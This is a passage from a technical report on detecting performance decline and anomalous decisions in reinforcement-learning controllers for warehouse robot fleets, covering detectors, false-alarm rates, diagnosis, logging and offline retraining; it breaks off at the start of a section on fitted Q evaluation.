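Testing for harm directly avoids most of these false alarms. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the average loss, such as the share of late orders, since monitoring began. It raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of that average exceeds the normal level. The estimate stays valid however often the operator checks it, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated daily on fresh data, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks.

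Because this method averages over a long period, it is slow to detect a decline that begins near the end. If 2% of orders are late for 900 hours and 5% for the next 100, the average is still only 2.3%, so the operator should restart the average at intervals. Input tests are useful as an early signal to investigate, but a change in inputs alone is a poor reason to retrain.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) suggests a good way to compare detectors before relying on them. The researchers changed the environments of frozen programs and defined failure in advance as a score below half the original. They then counted each detector's missed failures, alarms when nothing had changed, and alarms about programs that still worked. A warehouse operator could do the same in a simulator by closing aisles, slowing robots and altering demand. Halved throughput is far too lax a threshold for a warehouse,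 so the operator should choose a stricter one, such as a 5% loss.

### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, but seldom what. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, where staff stop responding to them. The main causes of a falling KPI leave different traces:

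| Cause | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Fault in the KPI data | Recorded throughput falls, but the dock scanners register as many parcels as before |
| Fault in the policy's inputs | Values freeze, go missing or jump, often after a software update, and real performance falls |
| Broken equipment | The loss is concentrated at one station, conveyor or aisle |
| Demand peak | Arrivals rise, throughput stays near its maximum and lead time grows |
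| Policy fault | Data and equipment are sound, and the policy loses ground to the reference controller on the same orders |

Checking the data first makes sense because a comparison with the dock scanners takes minutes and a false reading would distort every later step. The next step is to find where the loss occurs. If 20 picking stations normally complete 60 orders an hour each, a fall from 1,200 to 1,140 orders an hour could mean that one station has stopped or that all 20 have slowed by 5%. A broken conveyor would explain one stopped station, but a slowdown at all 20 suggests a cause that affects the whole floor. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes formal tests for doing this kind of search with prediction models. The tests look for subgroups with large losses and check whether changed inputs or changed outcomes explain them.

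The operator can narrow the search further by comparing the CUSUM's estimated start date with the maintenance log, the software update record and the release dates of new policies. The estimate may be off by several hours, so the operator should also look at events shortly before and after it.

If the policy's inputs look wrong, engineers can trace them back through the software that produced them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this locates the faulty component but doesn't show how much it affected the model. To find out, warehouse engineers can rebuild the correct inputs from raw sensor records and run the frozen policy on them offline. If the policy makes nearly the same decisions as it did live, the data fault is real but doesn't explain the decline.

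The simulated comparison with the reference controller, described earlier, can distinguish a demand peak from a policy fault. If both controllers slow down by similar amounts, the extra work is the likely cause. If only the policy slows down, it no longer suits the incoming orders. If neither slows down, the cause is probably something the simulator leaves out, such as the resurfaced floor. Outcomes should become less predictable when the environment changes, and the policy's actions should become harder to infer from outcomes when the agent degrades. Hafez and colleagues measure these two effects separately, which might help here, but they leave automatic diagnosis to future work.

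When several causes act at once, Shapley values can divide the total effect among them. Suppose the simulated lead time is 30 minutes under normal conditions, 36 with the new demand, 34 with a broken conveyor and 48 with both. The new demand adds 6 minutes if the conveyor works and 14 if it is broken, for an average of 10. The broken conveyor adds 4 minutes under the old demand and 12 under the new, for an average of 8. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the whole increase of 18 minutes.

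*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) combines Shapley values with a map of which parts of a system influence which others. It covers prediction models and uses examples about customers who leave a service, but the procedure also applies to a warehouse. Engineers find the variable that accounts for most of the change and check whether anything upstream of it has also changed. If not, the fault is in the component that produces the variable, such as a failed data job. If an outside cause explains the change, they ask whether it will last. A permanently closed aisle may require retraining, but a conveyor outage that is already over does not.

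## Detecting anomalous decisions

A KPI test can need hours of data, and a large fleet makes hundreds of thousands of decisions an hour, so an operator can get earlier warning by checking individual decisions. Monitoring software scores each decision by how far it departs from normal and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers have built many such detectors for reinforcement learning, but have tested them mostly on simulated games and single robots.

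### Observation, response and action

For each decision, the log shows what the controller observed, what it chose to do and what happened next. Any of these can be anomalous:

- The observation is anomalous if a failed sensor reports an empty queue at a station where ten robots are waiting.
- The response is anomalous if a robot takes 60 seconds over a trip that normally takes 40, perhaps because of a worn wheel.
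- The action is anomalous if the data are correct and the robots healthy, but the policy sends a seventh robot into an aisle with room for six.

Hardware faults need to be distinguished from bad actions because a technician can replace a sensor or a wheel, but an engineer has to examine the policy. *OIL-AD* (2024), which describes a detector for sequences of decisions, similarly separates anomalous intentions from unexpected transitions. A sensor fault can also look like a policy fault. If a failed sensor reports an empty queue, the policy will send more robots to that station, which is a sensible response to the reading it received.

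A detector that scores actions only by their rarity can flag good decisions and miss bad ones. If a spill blocks aisle 7, the best choice may be a detour that the policy has never used. The detector would flag that detour but accept the usual route, which the policy chooses 500 times a day and which now leads into the spill. According to *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), common outlier detectors often flag industrial robots' rare but normal tasks as mechanical faults.

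A policy can also handle a familiar situation badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes situations outside the range a system was designed for, those within that range that the training data barely cover, and those the model learned poorly despite having the data. In a warehouse, these might be a burst pipe, a rare type of tote, and an everyday crossing where the policy makes bad choices. A detector of unfamiliar data could flag the pipe and the tote, but probably not the crossing, because crossings were common in the training data.

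### Rule checks on actions

The simplest detector checks each proposed action and the current state against a list of rules, then passes or fails the action. For example, a rule might require a robot to have enough charge for the trip plus a reserve of 10%. If the trip needs 8% and the robot has 15%, the action fails. Other rules might forbid sending robots into a full aisle or releasing packages onto a full conveyor.

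The software can run rule checks before an action takes effect and block a bad action, and each alarm identifies the rule that was broken. However, rule checks detect only the mistakes that somebody thought to list. They also depend on correct data, so a robot that reports 30% charge when it has 5% will pass a check for low battery.

The number of blocked actions is also worth recording. If the checks blocked five actions a day in March and block 200 a day in June, the policy is probably encountering conditions it did not learn to handle, even though the checks are preventing harm.

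### Disagreement between networks

Another method trains several networks on different random samples of the same records and measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose each of $M$ networks predicts how long a trip will take. The score is the variance of their predictions:

$$z = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\hat{y}_m - \bar{y})^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average prediction. On a familiar route, five networks might predict 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 seconds, for a score of 2. In an unfamiliar situation they might predict 25, 35, 40, 55 and 70 seconds, for a score of 250. Predictions tend to differ more in situations where the networks had less training data. To set the threshold, the operator can run the networks on healthy records they did not train on and choose a score that only a small share of those records exceed.

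The score is available before the robot moves, but it doesn't account for the actual outcome. If a robot with a worn wheel takes a familiar route, all five networks predict about 40 seconds and the score stays low, even though the trip takes 60 seconds.

Engineers can look for anomalous decisions by training several policies from different random starting points and comparing their choices. Disagreement may mean that the situation is unfamiliar, but it may also mean that two choices are equally good, as when two idle robots are side by side and either could take the task. Disagreement alone is therefore a weak reason for an alarm.

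### Error of a learned transition model

A transition model predicts what should happen after an action, and the detector compares the prediction with what did happen. This takes four steps:

1. Engineers train a network on healthy records to predict the next state from the current state and the action, including how much the outcome normally varies.
2. The live controller takes an action, and the model predicts the result.
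3. When the result arrives, the software calculates the error relative to the normal variation.
4. The software raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold taken from healthy records.

Suppose the model predicts a trip of 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. A trip of 60 seconds is then 4 standard deviations longer than predicted, which is clear evidence of a problem. If the route passes a busy crossing and the standard deviation is 15, the same trip is only 1.3 standard deviations too long. A model that ignored this difference would raise false alarms at every busy crossing.

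Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a more cautious version called PEDM. It has several networks, each of which draws several possible next states. The score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest of them:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\|^2$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the real next state, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is the $k$-th next state sampled from network $m$. The score is high only if none of the networks produced a sample close to the real next state. In the tests, the threshold was the highest score on a set of healthy transitions kept out of training.

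A transition model's prediction errors can reveal worn wheels, slippery floors and some sensor faults, but not whether an action was wise. If the policy sends a seventh robot into a full aisle and the aisle jams, a good model will have predicted the jam, so the error will be small.

Amazon's *DeepFleet*, which learned robot movements from production records, is the closest thing to a transition model of a real warehouse. Amazon's published test did not use it to detect anomalies. DeepFleet's best network forecast congestion well, but its 60-second forecasts of robot positions were off by an average of 8.7 metres, even after the researchers corrected for timing differences. A model with errors that large would probably be better at detecting unexpected congestion in part of a floor than at detecting a single robot running a few seconds late.

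### Statistics over a stretch of trajectory

Some faults are visible only in a sequence of values. A queue of nine robots or of none may be normal, but a queue that alternates between the two every minute is not. A window detector looks for such faults by summarising the last few values of each signal and comparing the result with summaries from healthy operation.

One such detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 features for each window, including the minimum, the correlation between successive values and the strength of any regular cycles. It uses these features to score the window with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows get high scores because only a few splits separate them from the rest. DEXTER uses a separate forest for each signal and averages the scores.

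Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

$$k = s \, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

$w$ is the number of values in the window, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are constants that set the scale. The table shows three windows of queue lengths, with $s$ = 1 and $\sigma^2$ = 20:

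| Queue lengths | Mean | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.4 | 0.86 |
| 9, 9, 10, 9, 10 | 9.4 | 0.86 |
| 1, 8, 0, 9, 4 | 4.4 | 0.04 |

If the top row is normal, only the mean reveals the longer queue in the middle row, and only the similarity reveals the erratic queue in the bottom row.

### Comparison with a rule-based controller

The detectors trained on healthy records flag unfamiliar data or unexpected results, so they can miss a poor choice in a familiar situation. An operator can look for such choices by running a hand-written controller in parallel. This controller receives the same state as the policy and calculates an action, but does not control the robots.

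The policy is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the rule-based controller, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error. In the crossing example at the start, a simple rule would send robot A first, and the policy was right to choose B. A change in the share of disagreements is more informative. If the two controllers normally differ on 15% of decisions and now differ on 25%, either the policy is operating in new conditions or its inputs have changed.

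To find individual bad choices, the software can copy the current state into a simulator and run the policy's choice and the rule's choice forward for, say, five minutes each. It raises an alarm if the policy's choice uses at least ten more robot-minutes than the rule's. If a fleet makes 100 decisions a second and the two controllers disagree on 15% of them, the software would need to run 15 pairs of simulations every second, so the operator may have to check only a sample. Errors in the simulator also carry over into the comparison, and the method misses errors that both controllers make. A limited search found no published test of it on a warehouse fleet.

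### What the tests found

Most studies compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested their two-feature detector in three simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, and two tasks for a robot arm. They trained it on 45 episodes and tested it on 100. In 24 tests with noise that carried over from one step to the next, its AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16 and tied in one. In 20 tests from an older benchmark, with changes such as a heavier arm, its AUROC was higher in only three, tied in five and lower in 12. However, it took only about two seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. Two features are probably enough for a first detector at a warehouse.

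The same results show why a site might need more than one kind of detector. When the researchers severely changed one arm's actions or the forces on it, PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, while the two-feature detector scored only 0.65 to 0.72. When persistent noise affected how that arm moved, PEDM scored 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance, and the two-feature detector scored 0.70 to 0.87.

*OOD-RL-Bench* is a broader comparison, but it used only LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land with four engine commands. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and then tested nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. The faults began a third of the way through, which left 334 steps in which to detect them. Averages over all nine faults were as follows:

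| Detector | AUROC | Delay before alarm (steps) | False positives when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

PEDM ranked faulty steps best but was among the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in healthy data. No detector was best for every fault. All of them performed poorly on delayed observations, which contain plausible but outdated states, and the best AUROC there was 0.697. This is discouraging for warehouses, where status messages often arrive late.

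The study also shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. One method's anomaly score tends to rise during any flight, faulty or not. The method reached an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same flight, but only 0.539 when they compared each faulty step with the same moment of a normal flight.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested 15 detectors in a broader follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They used six simulations, with ten separately trained policies in each: LunarLander, a swinging two-part pendulum, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The main comparison used the four faults that worked properly in all six simulations: noisy sensors, missing sensor values, a sudden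 shift in the observations and a stuck actuator.

The researchers wanted to know whether it helps to predict backwards as well as forwards. A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or just that the situation is hard to predict. If difficult situations are hard to predict in both directions, subtracting one likelihood from the other should cancel the difficulty:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

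$q_f$ is the likelihood of the next state given the current state and action, and $q_r$ is the likelihood of the current state given the next state and the action. The detector measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that point in the episode and averages this over the last 20 steps.

The detector with both forward and backward models had the best average AUROC of the 15, at 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. A version with only the forward model showed no statistically significant difference in AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. The backward model therefore added no measurable benefit, and the researchers recommend leaving it out. The improvement over PEDM probably came from simpler choices, such as averaging over several steps and calibrating the score separately for each point in the episode.

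Window statistics with far fewer features than DEXTER's again scored nearly as high, at 0.898 against 0.905. DEXTER took a median of about 18 milliseconds to score one transition, while PEDM took 0.2 milliseconds. At DEXTER's speed, a fleet making 100 decisions a second would need nearly two processors to keep up.

In both benchmarks, the researchers kept a sound policy unchanged and disturbed its sensors, its actuators or the physics. The results therefore show how well detectors find anomalous observations and responses, but not how well they find bad choices by the policy. None of the simulations resembles a warehouse, because each has only one controlled body and no queues or traffic.

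The best evidence from physical hardware comes from a humanoid robot. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on simulated movements and set its thresholds from three one-minute runs of the real robot. They then tested it on 63 runs with deliberate faults, such as collisions, extra weight and failed motors, and on 15 normal runs. The monitor detected 54 of the faults, and adding simple checks that each reading was within its normal range raised this to 56. There was one false alarm in the normal runs, but with so few of them, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%.

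*Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) describes a dataset that may soon make a more relevant test for warehouses possible. It links transport jobs, dispatching events and the robot's state, including periods when an obstruction blocked the robot. The records come from a demonstration system rather than a busy warehouse, but they include dispatching decisions and their results.

### 360 false alarms an hour

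If a site has 1,000 robots and each needs a decision every 10 seconds, the controller makes 360,000 decisions an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal decisions will raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds.

Most alarms will be false, because real faults are so rare. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d \, n_f}{d \, n_f + f \, n_h}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of faulty decisions, $n_h$ is the number of healthy ones, $d$ is the share of faulty decisions that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false-positive rate. If 20 decisions an hour are faulty and the detector catches 90% of them, 18 of about 378 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 20. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%.

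The published detectors fall far short of this. At most thresholds in the November 2026 study, about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm, which would mean 18,000 false alarms an hour at this site. The unit also matters when comparing false-alarm rates. In simulation, Munn and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.5% of runs, which is far stricter than 0.5% of steps because their monitor makes 50 checks a second. At that limit, it detected 72% of faults, while the best competing detector found only 38%. The two detectors' AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.77, so AUROC alone would have understated the difference. An operator should ask for the number of false alarms per hour at the site's own volume of decisions.

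### Reducing the number of alerts

A persistence rule alerts staff only after several flags in a row. Whatever causes one false positive often lasts until the same robot's next decision, so three in a row are much more common than they would be if false positives were independent. If each false positive has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false alarms an hour form about 180 runs, and about 45 of these reach three in a row. Requiring three flags therefore cuts false alerts from 360 an hour to about 45. It also delays alerts by 20 seconds and misses single bad decisions, so an action that can do serious damage on its own, such as sending a robot with a nearly flat battery across the building, needs an immediate rule check.

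Averaging scores over time also improves detection but delays it. In the November 2026 study, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the new detector's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at a medium fault severity, but increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

Grouping alarms by zone helps because many real faults affect one place. If the floor has 20 zones, the 360 false alarms an hour average 1.5 per zone every five minutes. Software can alert staff only when a zone has at least eight alarms in five minutes. If false alarms are independent, this happens by chance about once a day. A spill that confuses every robot in a zone would quickly reach that limit. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, so the operator should set the limit using records of normal operation. Busy zones also need a higher limit than quiet ones.

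When an alert is local, the response can be limited to the same area. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) propose closing a small area around a fault, called a dead zone, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. Robots far enough away drive around it, and those inside stay put. They prove that the detours cause no collisions if robots keep a minimum distance from each other. They assume that a dead zone covers less than 1% of the floor, so the closed area should be smaller than the zones used to group alerts. Closing an aisle because of a false alarm also disrupts work, so it should require stronger evidence than sending someone to look.

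Staff should first check the alerts with the largest expected loss of robot time. They can estimate this loss by multiplying the chance that an alert is real by the robot-minutes the fault would waste. For example, an alert about the main aisle with a 5% chance of being real and a possible loss of 600 robot-minutes has an expected loss of 30 robot-minutes. An alert about one slow robot with a 50% chance of being real and a possible loss of 10 robot-minutes has an expected loss of 5, so staff should check the main aisle first, even though that alert is probably false. Records of past alerts are the best source for these probabilities.

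### When operators stop listening

If each of the 378 alarms took two minutes to investigate, they would occupy more than 12 people full-time. No site would pay for that, so staff would develop alert fatigue and start closing alerts without looking. This is reasonable when 19 alarms in 20 are false, but staff would ignore the real one too. A detector like this may be worse than none, because managers would wrongly believe that somebody is watching the fleet.

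A sensible approach is to set the thresholds to produce about as many alerts as staff can properly investigate, perhaps five an hour. Anomalies that don't trigger an alert can go into a log that engineers review each week. Staff should record whether each alert was real, so that engineers can adjust or switch off the checks that are nearly always wrong. Managers can insert a harmless test alert now and then to see whether anyone responds.

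An alert is more useful if it includes the robot, the location, the unusual value and the normal range. Munn and colleagues' monitor scores each sensor signal separately, which helps locate the fault. In simulation, this also improved detection by about 14% over a single average score, probably because many faults affect only a few signals. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a real production line where each detector covers one stage of the work, such as grasping a motor or inserting a cable. An alarm triggers either an automatic recovery or a request for an operator to fix that particular problem. The line also has a detector for foreign objects, which its designers do not treat as critical because they rarely disrupt the work.

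### When each robot looks normal

A fleet can behave badly even when every decision looks ordinary. Suppose a dispatcher assigns 200 transports in ten minutes, each equally likely to go to any of 20 aisles. Each aisle gets 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If aisle 7 gets 25, it will probably jam. The policy normally sends a robot there about once a minute, so none of the 25 assignments is suspicious on its own. The problem shows only in the total, which is nearly 5 standard deviations above average.

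An operator needs to test both individual robots and the fleet average, because each test can miss problems that the other detects. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 robots a delay score that normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a dusty floor raises every score by 0.5, no single robot stands out. But the fleet average has a standard deviation of only 0.03 if the scores are independent, so it is now about 16 standard deviations too high. In practice the average will vary more than this, because robots that share aisles also share delays. If only one robot has an abnormal score, say 5, that robot is an obvious outlier, but it raises the average by only 0.005, which is too little to notice.

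More advanced detectors judge each robot in the context of the others. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a network that uses the positions of a group of robots to predict how likely each robot's movement is, and flags unlikely movements. A robot leaving a busy station might be normal if others are taking over its work, but odd if none are. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) instead trains a network to compress and reconstruct the observations of a whole team. In simulation, a network trained on teams of one to three agents had a reconstruction error above the threshold for teams of four or five. The threshold was three standard deviations above the average error in training. This method would detect an unfamiliar fleet size, but it wouldn't show whether the policy could cope with that size.

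Timing between robots matters as well as position. *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection* (2025) reports that a learned detector recognised when teams of robots departed from their missions, including cases that depended on where and when each robot acted. Simpler methods could not do this reliably. In a warehouse, for example, two robots might each visit the right stations but in an order that leaves a packer without work.

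Finding the source of a problem is also harder in a fleet. A robot with a dragging wheel may slow down too little to raise an alarm, while the queue behind it grows until the monitor flags a healthy robot at the back. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulation. Its method flags an agent when small changes in its observations would have an unusually large effect on its policy. The method then works backwards to check whether another agent's actions amplified the disturbance, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source.

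Shefin and colleagues disturbed one agent at a time in 500 episodes of a game in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in 100 episodes of the video game StarCraft II. Their method identified the disturbed agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the game and the learning algorithm. It assumes that each failure has a single source, and the landmark game had only three or five agents. It also needs a separate policy for each agent, so it would not suit a warehouse where one central policy directs every robot. Engineers at such a site can start more simply with the record of which robot waited for which, and follow it back from the flagged robot to the one that first fell behind.

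## Training and evaluating a policy from warehouse logs

When engineers trace a decline in performance to the policy, they need to train a replacement, starting from logs of what the current controller did. They can use these logs to correct the simulator and then train in it, or they can train a policy on the logs directly. Both methods require more detailed logs than a KPI dashboard does.

### What to log

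Suppose a controller sets the pause between packages as they enter a conveyor. A useful record of one decision might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation, as the policy received it | At 14:00, conveyor 80% full, 420 packages waiting |
| Proposed action and its probability | One package every 2 seconds, probability 0.9 |
| Executed action | One package every 3 seconds |
| Override | Shift supervisor, because of a jam at dock 4 |
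| Outcomes, with times | Congestion and backlog until 14:30, late orders at 18:00 |
| Versions | Policy 12, layout 7 |

Most of these fields prevent mistakes that have occurred in live systems in other industries. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that learned which stories to show on the MSN homepage. One common mistake is to store a link to a database entry instead of the value the policy received. If the entry holds a queue length and another program updates it at 14:20, the training software will pair the policy's 14:00 decision with the wrong length.

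Overrides cause a similar problem. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and typical systems then record only the editors' choice. The logged probability is for the policy's choice, so it doesn't match the recorded action. A warehouse needs to log both the policy's choice, to which the probability applies, and the executed action, which produces the outcome.

Some outcomes also take longer to arrive than others. If engineers train on whatever has arrived by the end of the shift, the data will include quick successes but not stuck orders. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by waiting the same time after every decision, ten minutes for MSN, and entering a default value if no outcome has arrived by then. In a warehouse, the default for an unfinished transport should be a penalty, since zero could make a stuck robot look harmless.

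Engineers can use the version numbers to reproduce a decision. At MSN, the team found out why a model was faulty only after they could replay its whole run offline.

*Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) shows how such records fit together. Its laboratory dataset, mentioned earlier as a possible test for anomaly detectors, covers nine eight-hour shifts of one robot. Shared identifiers link 1,382 jobs to their operations and to 19,352 dispatch events, and timestamps link these records to the robot's position, speed and charge. An engineer can see whether a late job waited at a station or met an obstruction. Klein and Jeong discarded a tenth shift because a software error had stopped the system from creating jobs to move empty boxes. That shift had 121 jobs instead of about 150, so counting the records can reveal this kind of fault before training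 starts.

### Why the probability of each action matters

If the log includes the probability $p_t$ of each chosen action, engineers can estimate how another policy $\pi$ would have done:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_t) = a_t] \, r_t}{p_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the logged action, $r_t$ the reward and $N$ the number of decisions. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. If the live controller picks the fast setting 10% of the time, each fast decision has a weight of ten because it also represents the nine cases where the controller chose something else.

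This fails when the controller always makes the same choice in the same situation, as a frozen policy usually does, because the log contains no evidence about the alternatives. It also works badly for sequences of actions. If each logged action had a 10% chance of being chosen, a particular sequence of eight had a one in 100 million chance, so almost no logged sequence will match the new policy's.

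The food-delivery company DoorDash deliberately added the missing variety to its training data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes the company's live policy, which adjusts how heavily the dispatch software weighs fast delivery against combining orders. DoorDash first chose settings at random in 0.5% of its regions at a time for about two days. For another two days, it made half the choices at random and took half from a first trained policy. This produced about 3.46 million records. No setting differed from the normal one by more than 20%, and the existing software still assigned the couriers, so a bad random choice could do little harm. A warehouse could similarly choose at random between two idle robots that are almost equally far from a job.

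### Recalibrating the simulator

To recalibrate a simulator, engineers replay a recent day with that day's orders, layout and controller, and compare the simulated results with the logged ones. They adjust the simulator's parameters until the two agree, then check the adjusted simulator against logs from other days.

A simulator can match the logged time for one trip and still be wrong about others. Suppose robots take 36 seconds for a 40-metre trip with two turns, and 68 seconds for an 80-metre trip with two turns. The extra 40 metres take 32 seconds, so the robots drive at 1.25 metres per second and need two seconds per turn. Suppose the simulator has the right speed but allows only one second per turn. An engineer who looked only at the shorter trip might slow the simulated robots to 1.18 metres per second to match the 36 seconds. The simulator would then predict 44 seconds for a 40-metre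 trip with ten turns, which really takes 52, and the policy would learn to choose winding routes too often.

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, automate the comparison for digital twins, each a model that engineers keep matched to one real system. One of their measures expresses prediction errors in standard deviations, like the transition-model check described earlier. When the measures show that the model has become inaccurate, the software re-estimates the model's parameters from past operating data. Mertens and Denil demonstrated this on a gantry crane. They also cite a digital twin of a car-parts production line. Engineers update that twin's parameters when its error in the number of parts produced passes a threshold.

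The closest recent example with a robot fleet comes from a laboratory. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) describes a network that predicts how long robots will take to carry out a shared traffic plan. The researchers trained it in simulation, then adjusted it with timings from 100 runs of seven small robots. On 20 physical runs not used in training, its predictions were off by 9.3% on average. The researchers note that operators of large fleets could easily collect far more data.

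Claims about live synchronisation need checking against the experiments. Alam, Tanha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization* that their storage policy learns continuously from streaming operational data, but they measured its 29.66% reduction in picking time entirely in a simulated warehouse with four zones.

Even a simulator fitted to a large amount of live data can have errors much larger than the improvement it is used to measure. *Learning to Staff* (Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 31,366 work shifts to train policies that assign people to Amazon's package-sorting lines. One simulator learned from such records had a throughput error of 15.8%, compared with 9.5% for a hand-built one. The learned simulator was much better at predicting how full the buffers between stages were. In the learned simulators,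 the best policy raised throughput by 2.4% over the managers' recorded decisions.

Some of the simulator's error affects both sides of that comparison and cancels out, but the baseline is weak because replayed decisions, unlike a policy, can't react when the simulated lines diverge from the real ones. A policy that imitated the managers beat their replayed decisions by 1.6%, so perhaps two-thirds of the 2.4% reflects this handicap rather than better staffing. Kujanpää and colleagues warn that the result does not show an advantage over people in reality.

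Training can make simulator errors worse because it reinforces whatever actions earn the most reward, including those that earn it only because the simulator is wrong. *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the digital twin's predictions are uncertain. The policy then avoids situations that the twin represents poorly.

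### Learning directly from the logs

Offline reinforcement learning does without a simulator. The algorithm learns an action value $Q(s,a)$, the average return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For each logged decision, a standard algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The maximum is the source of the trouble. It covers every possible action, including those that the controller hardly ever took, and it favours whichever estimate is too high.

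Suppose the logs for a crowded conveyor contain 500 decisions to release packages slowly, 480 to release them at medium speed and two to release them fast. The true values are 8, 7 and 3, but both fast decisions happened to come just before a dock cleared, so the network estimates their value at 12. The policy will now pick the fast setting whenever the conveyor is crowded. The error also spreads to earlier situations. With a discount factor of 0.6, the value of the previous situation is overestimated by 0.6 × (12 − 8) = 2.4, and the one before that by 1.44. A policy that learned on a live floor would try the fast setting, cause a jam and correct its estimate, but offline training provides no new data to correct the error.

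More data of the same kind may not help. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) gives the example of one action that appears a million times and another that appears 100 times. A network trained to minimise its total error will be fit mainly to the common action, but the policy may choose the rare one.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by adding a penalty to the training loss. Wu and colleagues use the form

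$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \eta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $a$ is the logged action and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is dominated by the highest estimates, so reducing the penalty means lowering those and raising the values of logged actions. The push on each value depends on the gap between the action's share of the sum and its share of the logs. In the example, the fast setting makes up 97.6% of the sum but only 0.2% of the logs, so the algorithm pushes its value down hard. Slow and medium together make up 2.4% of the sum and 99.8% of the logs, so their values go up.

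CQL also lowers the estimated values of rare actions that are good. With a very large $\eta$, the policy does little more than imitate the old controller. The penalty also raises the training loss, so a low loss is a poor reason to choose a policy. At DoorDash, the same algorithm without the penalty reached a lower loss sooner. In a later two-week live test, the company's CQL policy increased the share of combined deliveries by about 0.5 percentage points with no significant change in delivery time. This is good evidence that offline training can work in a live logistics system, though DoorDash had randomised logs and only five possible actions.

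A simpler option is to train the policy to imitate all the logged decisions, then train it further on only the best shifts. In Kujanpää and colleagues' simulators, this gained 2.1%, close to the 2.4% from offline reinforcement learning, and the training was more stable. It is a sensible method to try first at a site with skilled staff.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under another one. Fitted Q evaluation is a common method for decisions with delayed effects, and it doesn't need action probabilities:

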